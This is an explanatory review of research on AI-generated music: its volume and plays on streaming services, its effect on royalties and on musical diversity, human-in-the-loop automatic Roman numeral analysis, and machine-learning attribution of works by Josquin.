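A human-made track was about four and a half times as likely as an AI-made one to reach 1,000 plays and ten times as likely to reach 100,000. Listeners were also less likely to follow an AI musician after a hit. Wu and colleagues compared the tracks artists released before and after their first song in the top 1% of its category. Median daily plays were 16 times higher for human musicians' later tracks and five times higher for AI musicians' later tracks.

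Recommendations may explain part of the gap in plays. Wu and colleagues mapped 33 million tracks linked by Spotify's recommendations. AI tracks made up 1.2% of this network, compared with 5.1% of the whole catalogue, and 84% of human-made tracks led to no AI tracks. The researchers interpret this as a sign that listeners prefer human music. But a track that Spotify rarely recommends will get fewer plays, so cause and effect could run in either direction. The researchers also began their search from Spotify's official playlists, which favour music that is already popular.

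### A few very busy accounts

Wu and colleagues classed an artist as an AI musician if they released at least one track labelled as AI, which gave about 371,000 AI musicians and 13.3 million human ones. AI musicians released an average of five tracks a month, compared with one for human musicians, and the most prolific account uploaded more than 60,000 AI tracks. The most varied 1% of AI musicians each released music in more than 12 genres. Wu and colleagues consider this range the best evidence of what they call a "spray and pray" strategy, in which people upload music of every kind and hope for a hit.

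To separate this strategy from more careful use, the researchers set a threshold of 30 tracks a month. Only 2.7% of AI musicians (9,891 accounts) exceeded it. By October 2025 this group was releasing more AI tracks each month than all the other AI musicians combined, although the others had released more through most of 2024 and early 2025. Production could be even more concentrated if some people run several accounts.

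The researchers call these accounts "slop artists", but their threshold measures speed rather than quality. Hits, which they defined as tracks with at least 6,000 plays a month (enough to earn roughly $200 a year), are a somewhat better measure of quality. In the latest month they studied, the fast group had 1,772 hits and the other AI musicians had 6,703, even though the fast group had released more tracks. Human musicians had about 72,000 new hits a month in late 2025, so AI music supplied roughly a tenth of new hits, far more than its share of all plays.

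Mass uploading also meets little resistance. Artists must upload to Spotify through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to streaming services. Wu and colleagues submitted eight AI songs to each of 11 distributors. Five of the distributors prohibit AI music, but four of those five accepted all eight songs.

### What people ask Suno and Udio for

*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025) examines what people want from a music generator, which upload counts don't show. The researchers collected the text attached to 101,953 songs that Suno and Udio users had published between May and October 2024, including prompts, lyrics and tags (short descriptions of style). They used an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and then grouped texts whose lists were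 close together.

Love was the most common subject of the English lyrics, but the largest group consisted of 854 worship songs, mostly Christian and Muslim. Other groups covered birthdays, pets, coffee, school, video games, the 2024 US election and cleaning the dishes. The songs about AI seemed about equally split between praise and criticism. Few people would hire a songwriter for a subject like cleaning the dishes, so many of these songs probably replaced nobody's work. They are some of the clearest evidence that generators widen access to making music, although the data don't show whether users valued the songs or played them more than once.

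Users mainly directed the music by listing qualities, such as "modern country, introspective, melodic", or by describing a song in a sentence. Many also put instructions in square brackets among the lyrics, most often to mark a verse or chorus. A few specified chord progressions or the length of a section, but a user guide warned that the model tended to ignore long strings of instructions or sing them.

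Some users wanted the sound of a particular artist. Suno blocked artists' names in its style box, while Udio replaced them with general descriptions. Casini and colleagues found 1,000 such replacements among the 20,519 Udio songs, covering 703 artists. The rapper XXXTentacion's name was the most common, with only 26 replacements. This wide spread of requests might help to preserve variety, but the count misses users who described an artist's style without naming the artist.

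There were 35,746 different tags, of which 80.7% appeared only once and 1,193 appeared at least ten times. These counts may overstate how much users' requests varied, because many of the tags that appeared only once were long phrases, and two users who want the same sad acoustic ballad can easily word it differently.

The study is also limited because its collection contains only songs that users chose to publish, its detailed analysis covers only English, and both services have changed a great deal since 2024. Casini and colleagues analysed words rather than sound, so they can't show whether the music for the 854 different worship lyrics also differed.

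### Regional genres that drift towards pop

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) compared the sound of 73,000 AI-generated tracks with that of 93,000 real recordings by about 9,300 artists from 79 countries. A language model turned each artist's profile into a style description and lyrics, which the researchers gave to Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion. For a Turkish band, the description included Turkish folk music, Sufi music, male vocals and satirical lyrics.

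To make the comparison, they used audio embeddings, which work like text embeddings except that recordings with similar sounds get similar lists of numbers. Each collection of recordings then forms a cloud of points, and a measure called the Fréchet audio distance shows how far apart two clouds are. If each recording had only one number instead of hundreds, the formula would be:

distance = (average₁ − average₂)² + (spread₁ − spread₂)²

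Suppose real ghazals, a form of sung poetry from South Asia and the Middle East, have an average of 10 and a spread (standard deviation) of 2, while real pop songs have an average of 3 and a spread of 3. If a model's ghazals have an average of 4 and a spread of 3, their distance from real ghazals is 6² + 1² = 37, and their distance from pop is 1² + 0² = 1. The model's output is much closer to pop than to the genre the user asked for.

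Solak and colleagues found that some generated tracks in regional genres were closer to real pop or rock than to their intended genre. They took the six regional genres with the worst scores and compared the generated tracks with real recordings of the same genre and of pop and rock. Mureka's tracks were closer to pop and rock in five of the six genres. Suno's opera and ghazals were closer to pop. The researchers highlight this drift for Mureka and Suno, so it may not apply to every generator.

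All four models also produced music that was closer to the real recordings for some parts of the world than for others. On one measure, Suno's distance from the real recordings was 6.6 for Northern America and 12.4 for sub-Saharan Africa. The amount of available music seems to matter more than geography alone. K-pop and southern hip hop, which have large audiences online, scored nearly as well as mainstream genres, while Australian pub rock scored badly despite coming from a rich country.

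The method may explain part of the drift. The style description for the Turkish band included "pop/rock", because the artist had played both, so the prompt may account for some of the pop in the output. Embedding models might also represent unfamiliar music poorly if they learned mostly from Western recordings. The researchers chose their published examples because listeners agreed that the track was closer to a mainstream style, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Suno has since replaced v4, the model they tested, with newer ones.

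### Is music becoming more alike?

In Deezer's latest listener survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding music to streaming services. No study appears to have tested this directly yet by comparing how varied people's released songs are with and without AI. The closest substitute is *MADlibs*, which measures the range of music that models produce.

The researchers tested three open models, MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm. They generated 10,000 prompts by each of five methods, which ranged from leaving the prompt empty to writing sentences with randomly chosen musical words. They used software to measure each track's key, tempo, instruments and changes in loudness. For comparison, they used 10,000 tracks by human musicians from a free online collection.

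One measure divides the width of a model's range by the width of the human range. If the middle 90% of human tracks had tempos between 70 and 170 beats a minute, and the model's had tempos between 95 and 145, the ratio would be 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. The researchers also compared how much switching models changed the music with how much switching prompting methods did.

They found that the models' range was narrower than that of human-made music in predictable ways, and that it depended more on the model than on the prompt. Some models favoured certain tempos, rarely produced silences or overused standard band line-ups. But the three models had different tendencies, so a population that used several generators would lose less variety than one that used only one.

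The prompts were synthetic, and real users choose which results to keep. They might keep the unusual ones, which would preserve variety, or the most familiar ones, which would reduce it. The researchers also left out Suno and Udio and generated only instrumental clips of 30 or 90 seconds.

Nguyen and colleagues' formula suggests that the loss of diversity also depends on which music researchers count. In the invented example of composers who share four suggestions, the loss is x²/9, where x is the share of works made with the model. If x is 0.5, as on Deezer's peak days, the loss is about 2.8%. If researchers weight songs by plays, x is closer to 0.003 and the loss is about one part in a million. A service can therefore fill up with similar songs while the music people hear stays about as varied as before. This calculation covers only fully AI-generated tracks. AI-assisted songs, which have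 real audiences, could have a much larger effect.

### How AI tracks affect musicians' royalties

Spotify and many other services pay for music from a shared pool in proportion to streams, a system known as pro rata. In simplified form:

payment for a track = royalty pool × (streams of the track ÷ all streams that count)

Suppose a service has a monthly pool of $1 million and human musicians receive 250 million streams. A songwriter with 1 million streams earns $4,000. AI tracks then add 5 million streams, which is about 2% of the new total. The pool stays the same size because it comes mainly from subscriptions.

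| Situation | Streams that count | Songwriter's payment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI music | 250 million | $4,000 |
| All AI streams count | 255 million | $3,922 |
| Service removes 85% of AI streams as fraud | 250.75 million | $3,988 |

In this example, the songwriter loses $78 if the service pays for every AI stream and $12 if it catches the fraud, so undetected fraud costs her far more than genuine listening to AI tracks does. The formula doesn't include the number of AI tracks on the service, so tracks that nobody plays don't reduce her income.

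AI music can also cost a musician money by attracting people who would otherwise have played her songs. Dilution of the royalty pool spreads the loss across all musicians, but the loss of listeners can be concentrated among a few. If people who want quiet piano music for studying switch to generated tracks, the average musician's income would barely change, but some pianists could lose much of theirs.

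Wu and colleagues estimated that AI music received about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties in each of the first five months of 2026, or about $13.4 million in total. They assumed that every play was worth the same, although payments vary by country. The 0.3% share is close to the share of genuine AI streams on Deezer calculated above, although the two services treat AI music very differently. About 7% of the AI tracks earned anything, and more than three quarters of those earned less than $10.

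Mass uploading can still be profitable despite these small sums. The researchers calculated that a Suno subscription and a distributor's annual fee cost about $126 a year for 6,000 tracks, or two cents each. Their figures imply that the average AI track earned about $1.60 in five months. A small minority of tracks earned nearly all of that money, and Wu and colleagues suspect that automated plays inflated the earnings of some of the most successful accounts. But because each track costs so little, an uploader needs very few successes to make a profit.

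Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that distributors could charge for each track, or charge very frequent uploaders more. A fee of $10 a track would exceed what most of the paid AI tracks earned. It would also burden human musicians, since two thirds of their tracks had fewer than 1,000 plays and so earned nothing on Spotify.

Forecasts of lost income are much higher than these measurements. Deezer cites a study by CISAC, an international body for royalty societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which put nearly 25% of creators' revenues at risk by 2028, worth up to €4 billion. That percentage is about 80 times AI music's current share of Spotify royalties, though the two aren't directly comparable because the forecast concerns future revenue and isn't limited to payments from one service. The forecast also depends on AI music becoming much more popular, whereas the present data mainly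 show a large increase in supply.

Streaming royalties are only part of a musician's income. Generators may replace more paid work in advertising, background music and session playing, where a client pays for a job and can accept a cheaper substitute without listeners choosing it. Casini and colleagues cite a Swedish advertising campaign for cinnamon buns as an example of AI music in marketing. If the agency would otherwise have hired a composer, that composer lost a fee, and streaming data would not show the loss.

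Evidence from other arts can't fill this gap. Illustrators and freelance writers mostly sell their work by the job, so a fall in their commissions might be a reasonable warning for composers of advertising music, but it would be a poor guide to royalties from a shared pool. The surveys of musicians don't settle the matter either, because their results on lost income differ widely. A better test would track the same musicians' earnings, starting before 2024, and compare those who depend on commissions with those who depend on concerts, which generators can't easily replace.

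### The songs that the counts miss

The Spotify study divides music into "AI-generated" and "human-made", but the second group includes every AI-assisted song that Deezer doesn't tag. It could mix unassisted recordings with songs that have an AI bass line or a melody from a chatbot. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear how yes-or-no detectors apply to tracks that combine AI and human parts. These songs may therefore be hard to separate afterwards, and the large gap in plays between the two groups can't show whether assistance makes songs more or less popular.

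The AI-generated group has a similar problem, because Deezer tags a whole album when it detects at least one AI track, and Wu and colleagues counted every track on those albums as AI-generated. They justified this by checking some well-known acts, including Timbaland, Grimes and The Velvet Sundown, which seemed to use AI consistently across their releases. But their data include 69,328 artists who release both AI and human-made tracks, and some of these artists may mix the two on one album.

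These mixed artists are probably the most interesting group for studying co-creation. Together with 35,902 former human musicians who now release only AI tracks, they make up about 28% of the AI musicians. The mixed artists may be musicians who use a generator for some projects, or people who use one to fill a catalogue faster. Comparing each artist's AI and human-made tracks would remove differences in fame and talent between artists, although it would still miss the AI-assisted songs.

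The generators' data don't show whether users wrote the lyrics they supplied. Only about a quarter of the Suno songs that Casini and colleagues collected came with a description from which a language model had written the lyrics. Users probably supplied the lyrics for many of the others, but they could have written them or copied them from ChatGPT.

Suno and Udio could provide much better evidence from their usage records, which could show how many users start from their own recordings, how many versions they generate and which sections they replace. Researchers could then compare the variety and play counts of songs that began with a user's melody and songs that began with a one-line prompt. The records would still miss work done in other programs, such as when a songwriter exports a generated bass line, replaces half of its notes and sings over the result.

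## Automatic harmonic analysis and the analyst who corrects it

A scholar's corrections to a model's harmonic analysis are easier to trace than a songwriter's changes to a generated bass line, because the scholar can compare the chord labels before and after and count the changes, while nobody can tell from a recording which notes the songwriter rewrote. The scholar can also compare both sets of labels with published analyses by experts. But experts often disagree with one another, so a label that differs from theirs may be a mistake or another reasonable reading.

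### Roman numerals in four chords

Roman numeral analysis, which names each chord by its place in the key, dates from the early nineteenth century. Tymoczko, Gotham and colleagues, who designed a text format for such analyses, report that Gottfried Weber's version became so popular that he complained that other theorists were stealing it.

The scale of C major runs C, D, E, F, G, A, B, and analysts number these notes from 1 to 7. Here are four chords in that key:

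| Notes, lowest first | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C–E–G | I | Major chord on the first note of the scale |
| F–A–D | ii6 | Minor chord on the second note, with F at the bottom instead of D |
| G–B–D–F | V7 | Major chord on the fifth note, with an extra note (F) |
| C–E–G | I | Home again |

The numeral gives the chord's root, the note the chord is built on. Capital numerals mean major chords and lowercase numerals mean minor ones. A complete label gives the local key, the degree (the root's place in the scale), the quality (such as major or minor) and the inversion (which note is at the bottom). For the second chord, these are C major, 2, minor and first inversion.

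In C major, composers often put G–C–E just before the V chord. It contains the same notes as the home chord, so one analyst may write I64, where 64 means that G is at the bottom. Another may hear the V chord as already begun in the bass, with C and E briefly delaying B and D, and write V(64). *Dilemmadata* (Hentschel, Karystinaios and colleagues, 2026) found that the two main annotation standards also differ, with RomanText using I64 or a special symbol and the DCML standard always using V(64). The chord is the seventh most common harmony in the paper's data, so the choice of standard changes many labels.

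Disagreement about the key affects even more labels. Suppose a passage in C major contains D–F♯–A and then G–B–D. An analyst who stays in C labels these chords V/V (the V chord of G) and V. One who thinks the music has moved to G major labels them V and I. In *RNBert*, Sailor (2024) describes a case from the finale of a Beethoven quartet. The human annotator changed key to C and Sailor's model stayed in F, so nearly all the model's labels counted as wrong, although Sailor considers both readings acceptable.

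### How often analysts agree

Koops, de Haas and colleagues (2019), in *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music*, hired four professional musicians to label the chords of 50 popular songs by ear. On average, two musicians' labels matched for 73% of the music when the researchers counted only major and minor chords, and for 54% when they used the most detailed labels. The four used 290 different labels between them, but only 56 appeared in everyone's work. The instruments they played seem to have influenced their choices too. In Rick James's "Super Freak", the guitarists and pianists tended to choose chords that fitted their own instrument's part.

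Two theorists who analysed rock songs, Trevor de Clercq and David Temperley, agreed much more often. Koops and colleagues report that the pair gave the same root relative to the key 92.4% of the time. According to Rock Corpus' *Harmonic Analyses*, the two worked separately by ear and left most of their differences unresolved. But they corrected what they considered errors before measuring agreement, and the figure doesn't cover chord quality or inversion.

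For classical scores, the closest measure comes from *A Semi-Automated Workflow Paradigm for the Distributed Creation and Curation* (Hentschel, Moss and colleagues, 2021). Trained theorists labelled the chords in trio sonatas by Arcangelo Corelli, other experts reviewed the labels, and both groups discussed any changes until they agreed. Of the 8,542 labels, 62.6% were never changed. Many of the changes involved fine distinctions. In C major, for example, C–E–G–B♭ can be labelled I7 or V7/IV, the chord that leads to F.

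| Music | What had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pop songs | Major or minor chord | 73% |
| Pop songs | Most detailed chord label | 54% |
| Rock songs | Root relative to the key, after corrections | 92% |
| Corelli sonatas | Full label, unchanged after review | 63% |

The Corelli figure doesn't measure how often analysts agree independently. A reviewer may accept a label she wouldn't have chosen, which raises the figure, while an annotator's revisions of her own labels count as changes, which lowers it. No study appears to have published the rate at which two analysts, working separately, give the same complete Roman numeral to the same chord in a classical score. Devaney, Arthur and colleagues (2015), in *Theme and variation encodings with roman numerals (TAVERN)*, had two experts analyse each piece. The experts sometimes chose different numerals but agreed on the chords' function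 within the phrase. Dilemmadata could provide another test, but of the 99 pieces its two source collections share, 70 have the same analyses in both, which leaves at most 29 to compare.

The fairest ceiling for judging a model is how often human analysts agree with each other, because it makes little sense to expect software to match one analyst more often than a second analyst would. For complete Roman numerals, a rough estimate is 63%. A model can still score higher. Koops and colleagues found that the best systems for recognising chords in pop recordings exceeded human agreement by about 10%, and suggest that the systems had adapted to particular annotators' habits. Such a score shows that a system imitates those annotators well, but not that it analyses harmony better than other experts.

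A better scoring system would also distinguish between near misses and serious errors. In *Explaining harmonic inter-annotator disagreement*, Selway, Koops and colleagues (2020) explained 82% of the pop data with a theory that groups chords by function, compared with 66% by comparing only the chords' notes. Hentschel and colleagues propose training models on probabilities instead of single answers. If two of three analysts preferred V(64), for example, the model's target would be two thirds V(64) and one third I64.

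### How a model labels a chord

General-purpose language models can also read scores, but specialised systems have the strongest published results on these benchmarks. Some of these systems treat a score as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. *AnalysisGNN* (Karystinaios, Hentschel and colleagues, 2025) makes every note a point and draws lines between notes that start together, notes that follow one another, and notes that start while another is still sounding.

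Each note begins as a list of numbers that record its pitch, spelling and length. The network then updates every note's numbers using those of its neighbours. After one round, the C in G–C–E carries information about the G and E that sound with it and the B that follows it. After three rounds, it carries information from notes three lines away. This helps with the ambiguous chord, because a move from C and E down to B and D is evidence for V(64).

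A graph captures local relationships well, but a model also needs to train on a lot of music, and labelled scores are scarce. Sailor's collection, the largest for this task at the time, had 1,404 scores. RNBert therefore starts from MusicBERT, a sequence model that other researchers had trained on more than a million unlabelled MIDI files by hiding notes and making it predict them. Predicting a hidden note is easier with some knowledge of the likely key and chord, so the model probably learns a good deal about harmony from this training. Sailor then trained part of the model further on labelled scores.

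These systems use separate outputs for the parts of a label because there are too many combinations to learn one by one. With 24 keys, seven degrees, nine common qualities and four inversions, there are 6,048 possible labels, many of them very rare. Separate outputs reduce this to 24 + 7 + 9 + 4 = 44 options.

The disadvantage is that the parts may not fit together. Suppose a passage could be I (C–E–G) or vi6 (C–E–A), and the model assigns them about equal probability. The degree output may be 1 while the inversion output is "first inversion", giving I6, which fits neither reading. Sailor reduced this problem by predicting the key first and giving it to the other outputs.

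Sailor also tested the model with the annotator's key in place of its own prediction. Accuracy on the degree rose from 74.9% to 85.9%. One key can cover dozens of chords, so an analyst may be able to help a model with little work by marking the keys. But part of the gain comes from the model following the annotator's choice where two keys are acceptable.

### Four parts and a whole label

In *From Prediction to Collaboration* (July 2026), Karystinaios, Hentschel and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their model, RNHybrid, feeds note descriptions from a version of MusicBERT into a graph network, which predicts about 20 properties of every note. They tested it on Dilemmadata, which merges the AugmentedNet dataset, a standard benchmark, with the larger Distant Listening Corpus. The merged dataset contains 1,621 pieces and more than 2.8 million labelled notes.

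The first test was blind, meaning that the model received the score and no labels.

| Part of the label | AugmentedNet test set | Distant Listening test set |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Quality | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| Inversion | 79.9% | 81.7% |
| Local key | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| All four correct | 57.6% | 57.8% |

Each part is right 71 to 87% of the time, but the whole label is right only about 58% of the time, because one wrong part spoils it. That is still much better than chance combinations would give. If errors in the four parts were independent, the expected result on the AugmentedNet test set would be:

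0.732 × 0.815 × 0.799 × 0.846 = 0.40

The observed whole-label score of 0.576 means that errors cluster, so a chord with one wrong part is likely to have others. Per 100 labels, the model makes about 81 mistakes in individual parts, spread over only 42 labels, or about 1.9 each. Independent errors would affect 60 labels, with about 1.4 mistakes each. Clustering therefore gives an analyst fewer labels to correct but more changes to make in each. These figures are approximate because the study uses slightly different measures for whole labels and for parts.

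Some errors cluster because a Roman numeral names a chord relative to its key. If a model identifies an A minor chord correctly but chooses G major instead of C major as the key, it will also get the degree wrong, since the chord is ii in G and vi in C. Other clusters probably fall in difficult or ambiguous passages, where human analysts would also disagree.

The 58% is not far below the rough human ceiling of 63%, although the two figures come from different music and were counted differently. Progress has been slow on the older benchmark, the AugmentedNet test set, where RNHybrid improved on RNBert's 57.4% by only 0.2 points. On the Distant Listening test set, RNHybrid was six points ahead of AnalysisGNN.

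A model can do much worse on a collection whose music and labelling conventions differ from its training data. In the 2025 AnalysisGNN study, RNBert scored 30.1% on the Distant Listening test set. When Karystinaios and colleagues retrained a similar model on the combined data for the 2026 study, it reached 50.9%. A scholar who follows a convention missing from the training data should therefore expect to make more corrections than the reported accuracy implies.

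### When the analyst supplies some of the labels

The second test in the 2026 study is closer to assistance. Karystinaios and colleagues trained a separate version of the model to accept some labels as fixed and fill in the rest. They then gave it between 5% and 95% of the expert labels and measured its accuracy on the hidden ones.

The last column of this table is a rough calculation of how many labels an analyst would have to write or correct to end up with 100 correct ones.

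| Labels supplied | Accuracy on the rest, AugmentedNet | Accuracy on the rest, Distant Listening | Labels to write or correct per 100 (AugmentedNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind model) | 57.6% | 57.8% | 42 |
| 5% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 45 |
| 25% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 54 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 67 |
| 75% | 74.9% | 72.7% | 81 |
| 95% | 83.1% | 80.1% | 96 |

The model is more accurate when it is given some of the labels. With half of them, it gets about two thirds of the others right, and with 95% it gets 80 to 83% right. But supplying labels before seeing the model's output takes more work than it saves. For every 100 labels, an analyst who writes 50 and then corrects 17 of the rest has written or corrected 67, whereas the model's output without any supplied labels would need only 42 corrections.

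In this test, however, Karystinaios and colleagues hid labels at random, and they warn that this doesn't reproduce the order or location of an analyst's edits. Our quartet scholar would leave correct labels alone and change wrong ones, often several in a row where the key is unclear. Those corrections might be more informative than random labels, because they fall where the model has gone wrong. If each correction led the model to fix one other label without spoiling any, she would need about 21 corrections instead of 42.

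An analyst's edits could help the model less than random labels do. Random labels give the model evidence on both sides of most gaps, but an analyst who works from the first bar to the last gives it no labels for the music ahead. The test may also be easier than real work because the model labels individual notes. Several notes usually belong to the same chord, so a hidden note may be next to one whose label already gives the answer.

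Recordings of real editing sessions would settle much of this. Researchers could replay a scholar's corrections in order and count how many other labels the model then improved or worsened.

### Choosing among ranked candidates

Karystinaios and colleagues have also built a prototype interface in which an analyst clicks a note in the score and sees the three most likely Roman numerals, each with a probability. She can see separate lists for the note, for all notes that start at the same time, for the beat and for the bar. These separate lists matter because analysts usually write one label where the harmony changes, while the model makes about 20 predictions for every note.

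When the analyst picks a candidate label, the program colours the underlying predictions green if they match it and red if they don't. In the paper's example, three predictions don't match. She can then edit one property, such as the key, and the model predicts the related labels again while keeping her edit fixed. To save time, the software runs the computationally heavy MusicBERT step only once per score and reuses the result.

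The program is guaranteed to keep any label the analyst has fixed. If she has read and accepted a label but not fixed it, a later edit could change it without her noticing. Fernandes and colleagues' composing model had the same weakness, since it sometimes altered bars that users had not asked it to change.

The researchers have not yet tested the interface with musicologists. They plan to study annotation speed, how people correct the model and how useful they find it.

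### What a scholar gains and risks

The clearest potential gain from automatic analysis is the ability to label far more music. The four musicians in Koops and colleagues' study took about 20 minutes per pop song, so labelling 1,000 songs would take one person more than 300 hours. Gotham, Micchi and colleagues (2023), whose *When in Rome* collection contains more than 2,000 human analyses, argue that large collections let theorists check claims about what is "typical" of a composer or style. They also suggest using automatic analyses to search quickly for passages worth studying. Sailor considers the models ready for large musicological studies.

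That seems right for searching, where a scholar looks at each result before using it, but riskier for counting. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pieces, but systematic errors don't. If a model usually labels a short change of key as a V/V chord and human analysts usually don't, it will undercount key changes no matter how many scores it processes. A scholar could estimate this bias by correcting a random sample of pieces by hand.

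Gotham and colleagues acknowledge that starting from a machine's analysis can nudge the analyst towards its decisions. They argue that the gain in efficiency is worth it, and that a serious analyst will fix what she dislikes or start from a blank template. Correction works well for plain mistakes but less well for ambiguous chords. If the program suggests I64 where she would have written V(64), the suggestion doesn't look wrong, so she may accept it. Showing three candidates should help, but one is still listed first.

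Researchers could measure this nudge directly by choosing chords with two defensible labels and randomly deciding which label each analyst sees first. If analysts chose I64 more often when it came first, the difference would be the effect of the suggestion.

The effect could also feed back into the models. Accepted suggestions may end up in the next training collection, where they would look like independent human judgements that agree with the model. The model's measured accuracy would then rise even if its analyses were no better. Scholars' readings would also become less varied, much as stories did when many writers drew on the same AI ideas.

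Analysts can keep more of the judgement by dividing the work differently. In *When in Rome*, a scholar can write down the main notes of each chord and let the software turn them into Roman numerals. *What if the 'When' Implies the 'What'?* (Gotham, Kleinertz et al., 2021) tested how well a simple program can identify chords and keys when a person marks only where they change, and the 2023 paper describes the accuracy as surprisingly good. Marking the changes already involves interpretation, since a scholar who marks no change between G–C–E and G–B–D–F has decided that the first chord belongs to V.

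The analyst would also lose the exchange of reasons if the software replaced a colleague. In the Corelli project, reviewers had to give a reason for each change, and annotators could argue back in writing. RNHybrid's interface shows which predictions conflict with a label but gives no musical argument for preferring another label.

The training data also limit which music these tools suit. Sailor's labelled scores are all classical, and nearly all are for small ensembles, such as piano sonatas and string quartets. That works well for a quartet scholar, but the collections include analyses of all Beethoven's quartets. If she studies one of these, the model may have trained on an analysis of it, and its suggestions would then be poor evidence that an independent reader agrees with her.

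Roman-numeral analysis fits other music less well. In a blues in C, C–E–G–B♭ is often the home chord, so I7 is the natural label. Classical composers typically use the same notes to lead to F, so a model trained on their music will probably prefer V7/IV. *When in Rome* covers music from slightly before 1600 to slightly after 1900, and its compilers included only repertoire where Roman numerals clearly apply. A model trained only on pieces labelled with Roman numerals gets no examples where the best answer is to use a different method.

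## Attribution, score search and language models that read music

Roman numeral analysis doesn't fit the music of Josquin des Prez well, because he died in 1521, before major and minor keys became the norm. But a program can still count how often his singers leap a sixth or share the same note. Scholars use such counts for attribution (deciding who composed a work of disputed or unknown authorship), for searching large collections and for comparing whole periods of music. Asking a language model about a score might be easier, but the models tested so far often misread notation.

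### Learning a style from counts

The program jSymbolic computes numerical features from a score. They include the range in semitones from the lowest note to the highest, and measures of repeated notes, the intervals between voices, rhythm, and how often voices move in parallel. Josquin's motet *Ave Maria ... virgo serena* has a range of 34 semitones, and 18.1% of its notes are repeats. A Kyrie by the older composer Johannes Ockeghem has a range of 26 semitones, and 8.4% of its notes are repeats.

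A classifier compares many pieces because two pieces can't define two styles. McKay and Cumming (2026), in *Corpus Studies and Feature Extraction Using jSymbolic Part 2*, show how this works with two features. Ockeghem's pieces tend to have more sixths between voices than Josquin's. From this feature alone, a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, identified the composer correctly 62% of the time. The average number of notes between the peaks and troughs of the melodies gave 57%. With both features, the program could treat each piece as a point on a graph and draw a curve between the two composers' pieces, which raised accuracy to 80%. With 721 feature values, accuracy reached 93.9%.

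Counting musical features can also correct experts' expectations. Before seeing the numbers, Cumming and the theorist Peter Schubert made nine predictions about how Ockeghem's music would differ from Josquin's. Three were right, but in four cases there was no difference, and in two, including the amount of dissonance, the difference went the other way. However, jSymbolic measures only what its designers can define precisely, so it does not cover the sung text or the ways in which voices imitate one another.

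A classifier may also learn the habits of editors instead of composers. If one collection gives every piece a tempo of 120 beats a minute and another gives varied tempos, a classifier could tell their composers apart by tempo alone. *Exploring Composer Attribution in Motet Cycles Using Machine Learning* tests motets that may be by Loyset Compère. Its scores came from several sources, so it left out features that depend on editing practice.

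### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose a test set contains 95 works by other composers and five by the composer in question. A program that always answers "not him" is right 95% of the time but never finds any of his works. Balanced accuracy reveals the problem by giving both groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of his works recognised + share of other works rejected) ÷ 2

| | Always "not him" | Useful classifier |
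|---|---|---|
| His works recognised | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Other works rejected | 95 of 95 | 86 of 95 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |

The useful classifier has the lower accuracy. Balanced accuracy doesn't measure the chance that a new attribution is correct, either. Only four of the 13 works this classifier credits to the composer are his.

Simonetta (2025), in *Style-based Composer Identification and Attribution of Symbolic Music Scores*, reviewed 58 papers and found that much of the field validates its results poorly. Of 88 experiments, he rated the evaluation good in 27, questionable in 21 and unreliable in 40. Many papers reported plain accuracy on groups of unequal size or tested their models on only one portion of the data. He judged the papers by whether they could support an attribution, a stricter standard than some were meant to meet. Distinguishing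 Bach from Chopin is a reasonable first test of software, but it shows little about whether the software can distinguish contemporaries who wrote in the same style.

Simonetta also points out that these studies give the program a fixed list of composers, so it will name the wrong one if the true author isn't on the list. He found only three real disputes that researchers had tackled with such models: some keyboard fugues once credited to Bach, the works of Josquin, and the songs of Lennon and McCartney.

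### Which works did Josquin write?

Josquin became internationally famous just as printing was changing how music circulated. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford professor of music unravels centuries-old authorship mystery*, nearly two thirds of the music bearing his name began to circulate only after his death. Agreement between sources can also mislead, because seven copies that name Josquin may all come from one unreliable original.

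Jesse Rodin of Stanford and Joshua Rifkin of Boston University therefore treated each work as "guilty until proven innocent", meaning not by Josquin without good evidence. They sorted the 346 works attributed to him as follows:

| Group | Works |
|---|---|
| Core works, with reliable sources | 54 |
| Provisionally accepted | 49 |
| Problematic | 35 |
| The rest | 205 |
| Lost | 3 |

One of the core works, *Domine, non secundum peccata*, carries Josquin's name in a Sistine Chapel choir book. A scribe copied it there around 1490, while Josquin was a singer in the chapel, so Rodin considers this one manuscript enough to attribute the work to him.

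McKay and Cumming (2024), in *New Tools for Old Questions*, tested whether the notes alone supported this ranking. They extracted 801 feature values from each score and trained classifiers on the core works and 799 pieces from outside the Josquin list. To measure reliability, they repeatedly trained on some of these pieces and classified the rest. The last column is calculated from their results.

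| Music | Josquin's pieces recognised | Other pieces rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass movements | 79% | 97% | 95% | 88% |
| Motets | 65% | 93% | 89% | 79% |
| Secular music | 20% | 96% | 92% | 58% |

The classifier's 92% accuracy on secular pieces is misleading. The figures imply that only about 5% of these pieces were Josquin's, so always answering "not Josquin" would have scored about 95%. The result for masses is much stronger, but McKay and Cumming counted each movement as a separate piece, and movements of one mass often share musical material. The 79% may be too high if movements from the same mass were in both the training and test sets.

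They then classified the less certain works. The classifiers generally labelled a smaller share of the pieces as Josquin's in groups with weaker historical evidence. In an earlier version of the study, which used six levels of certainty set by Rodin, the classifier labelled 48.6% of the "tricky" pieces as Josquin's, 17.2% of the "questionable" ones, 14.0% of the "doubtful" ones and 5.5% of the "very doubtful" ones.

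This is good support for the ranking as a whole, because the classifier used only the notes and the historians relied mainly on sources. But the two aren't fully independent. Rodin and Rifkin also considered style when they provisionally accepted works, and the classifier learned Josquin's style from their core works. If some of those 54 attributions were wrong, the classifier would have learned the mistake.

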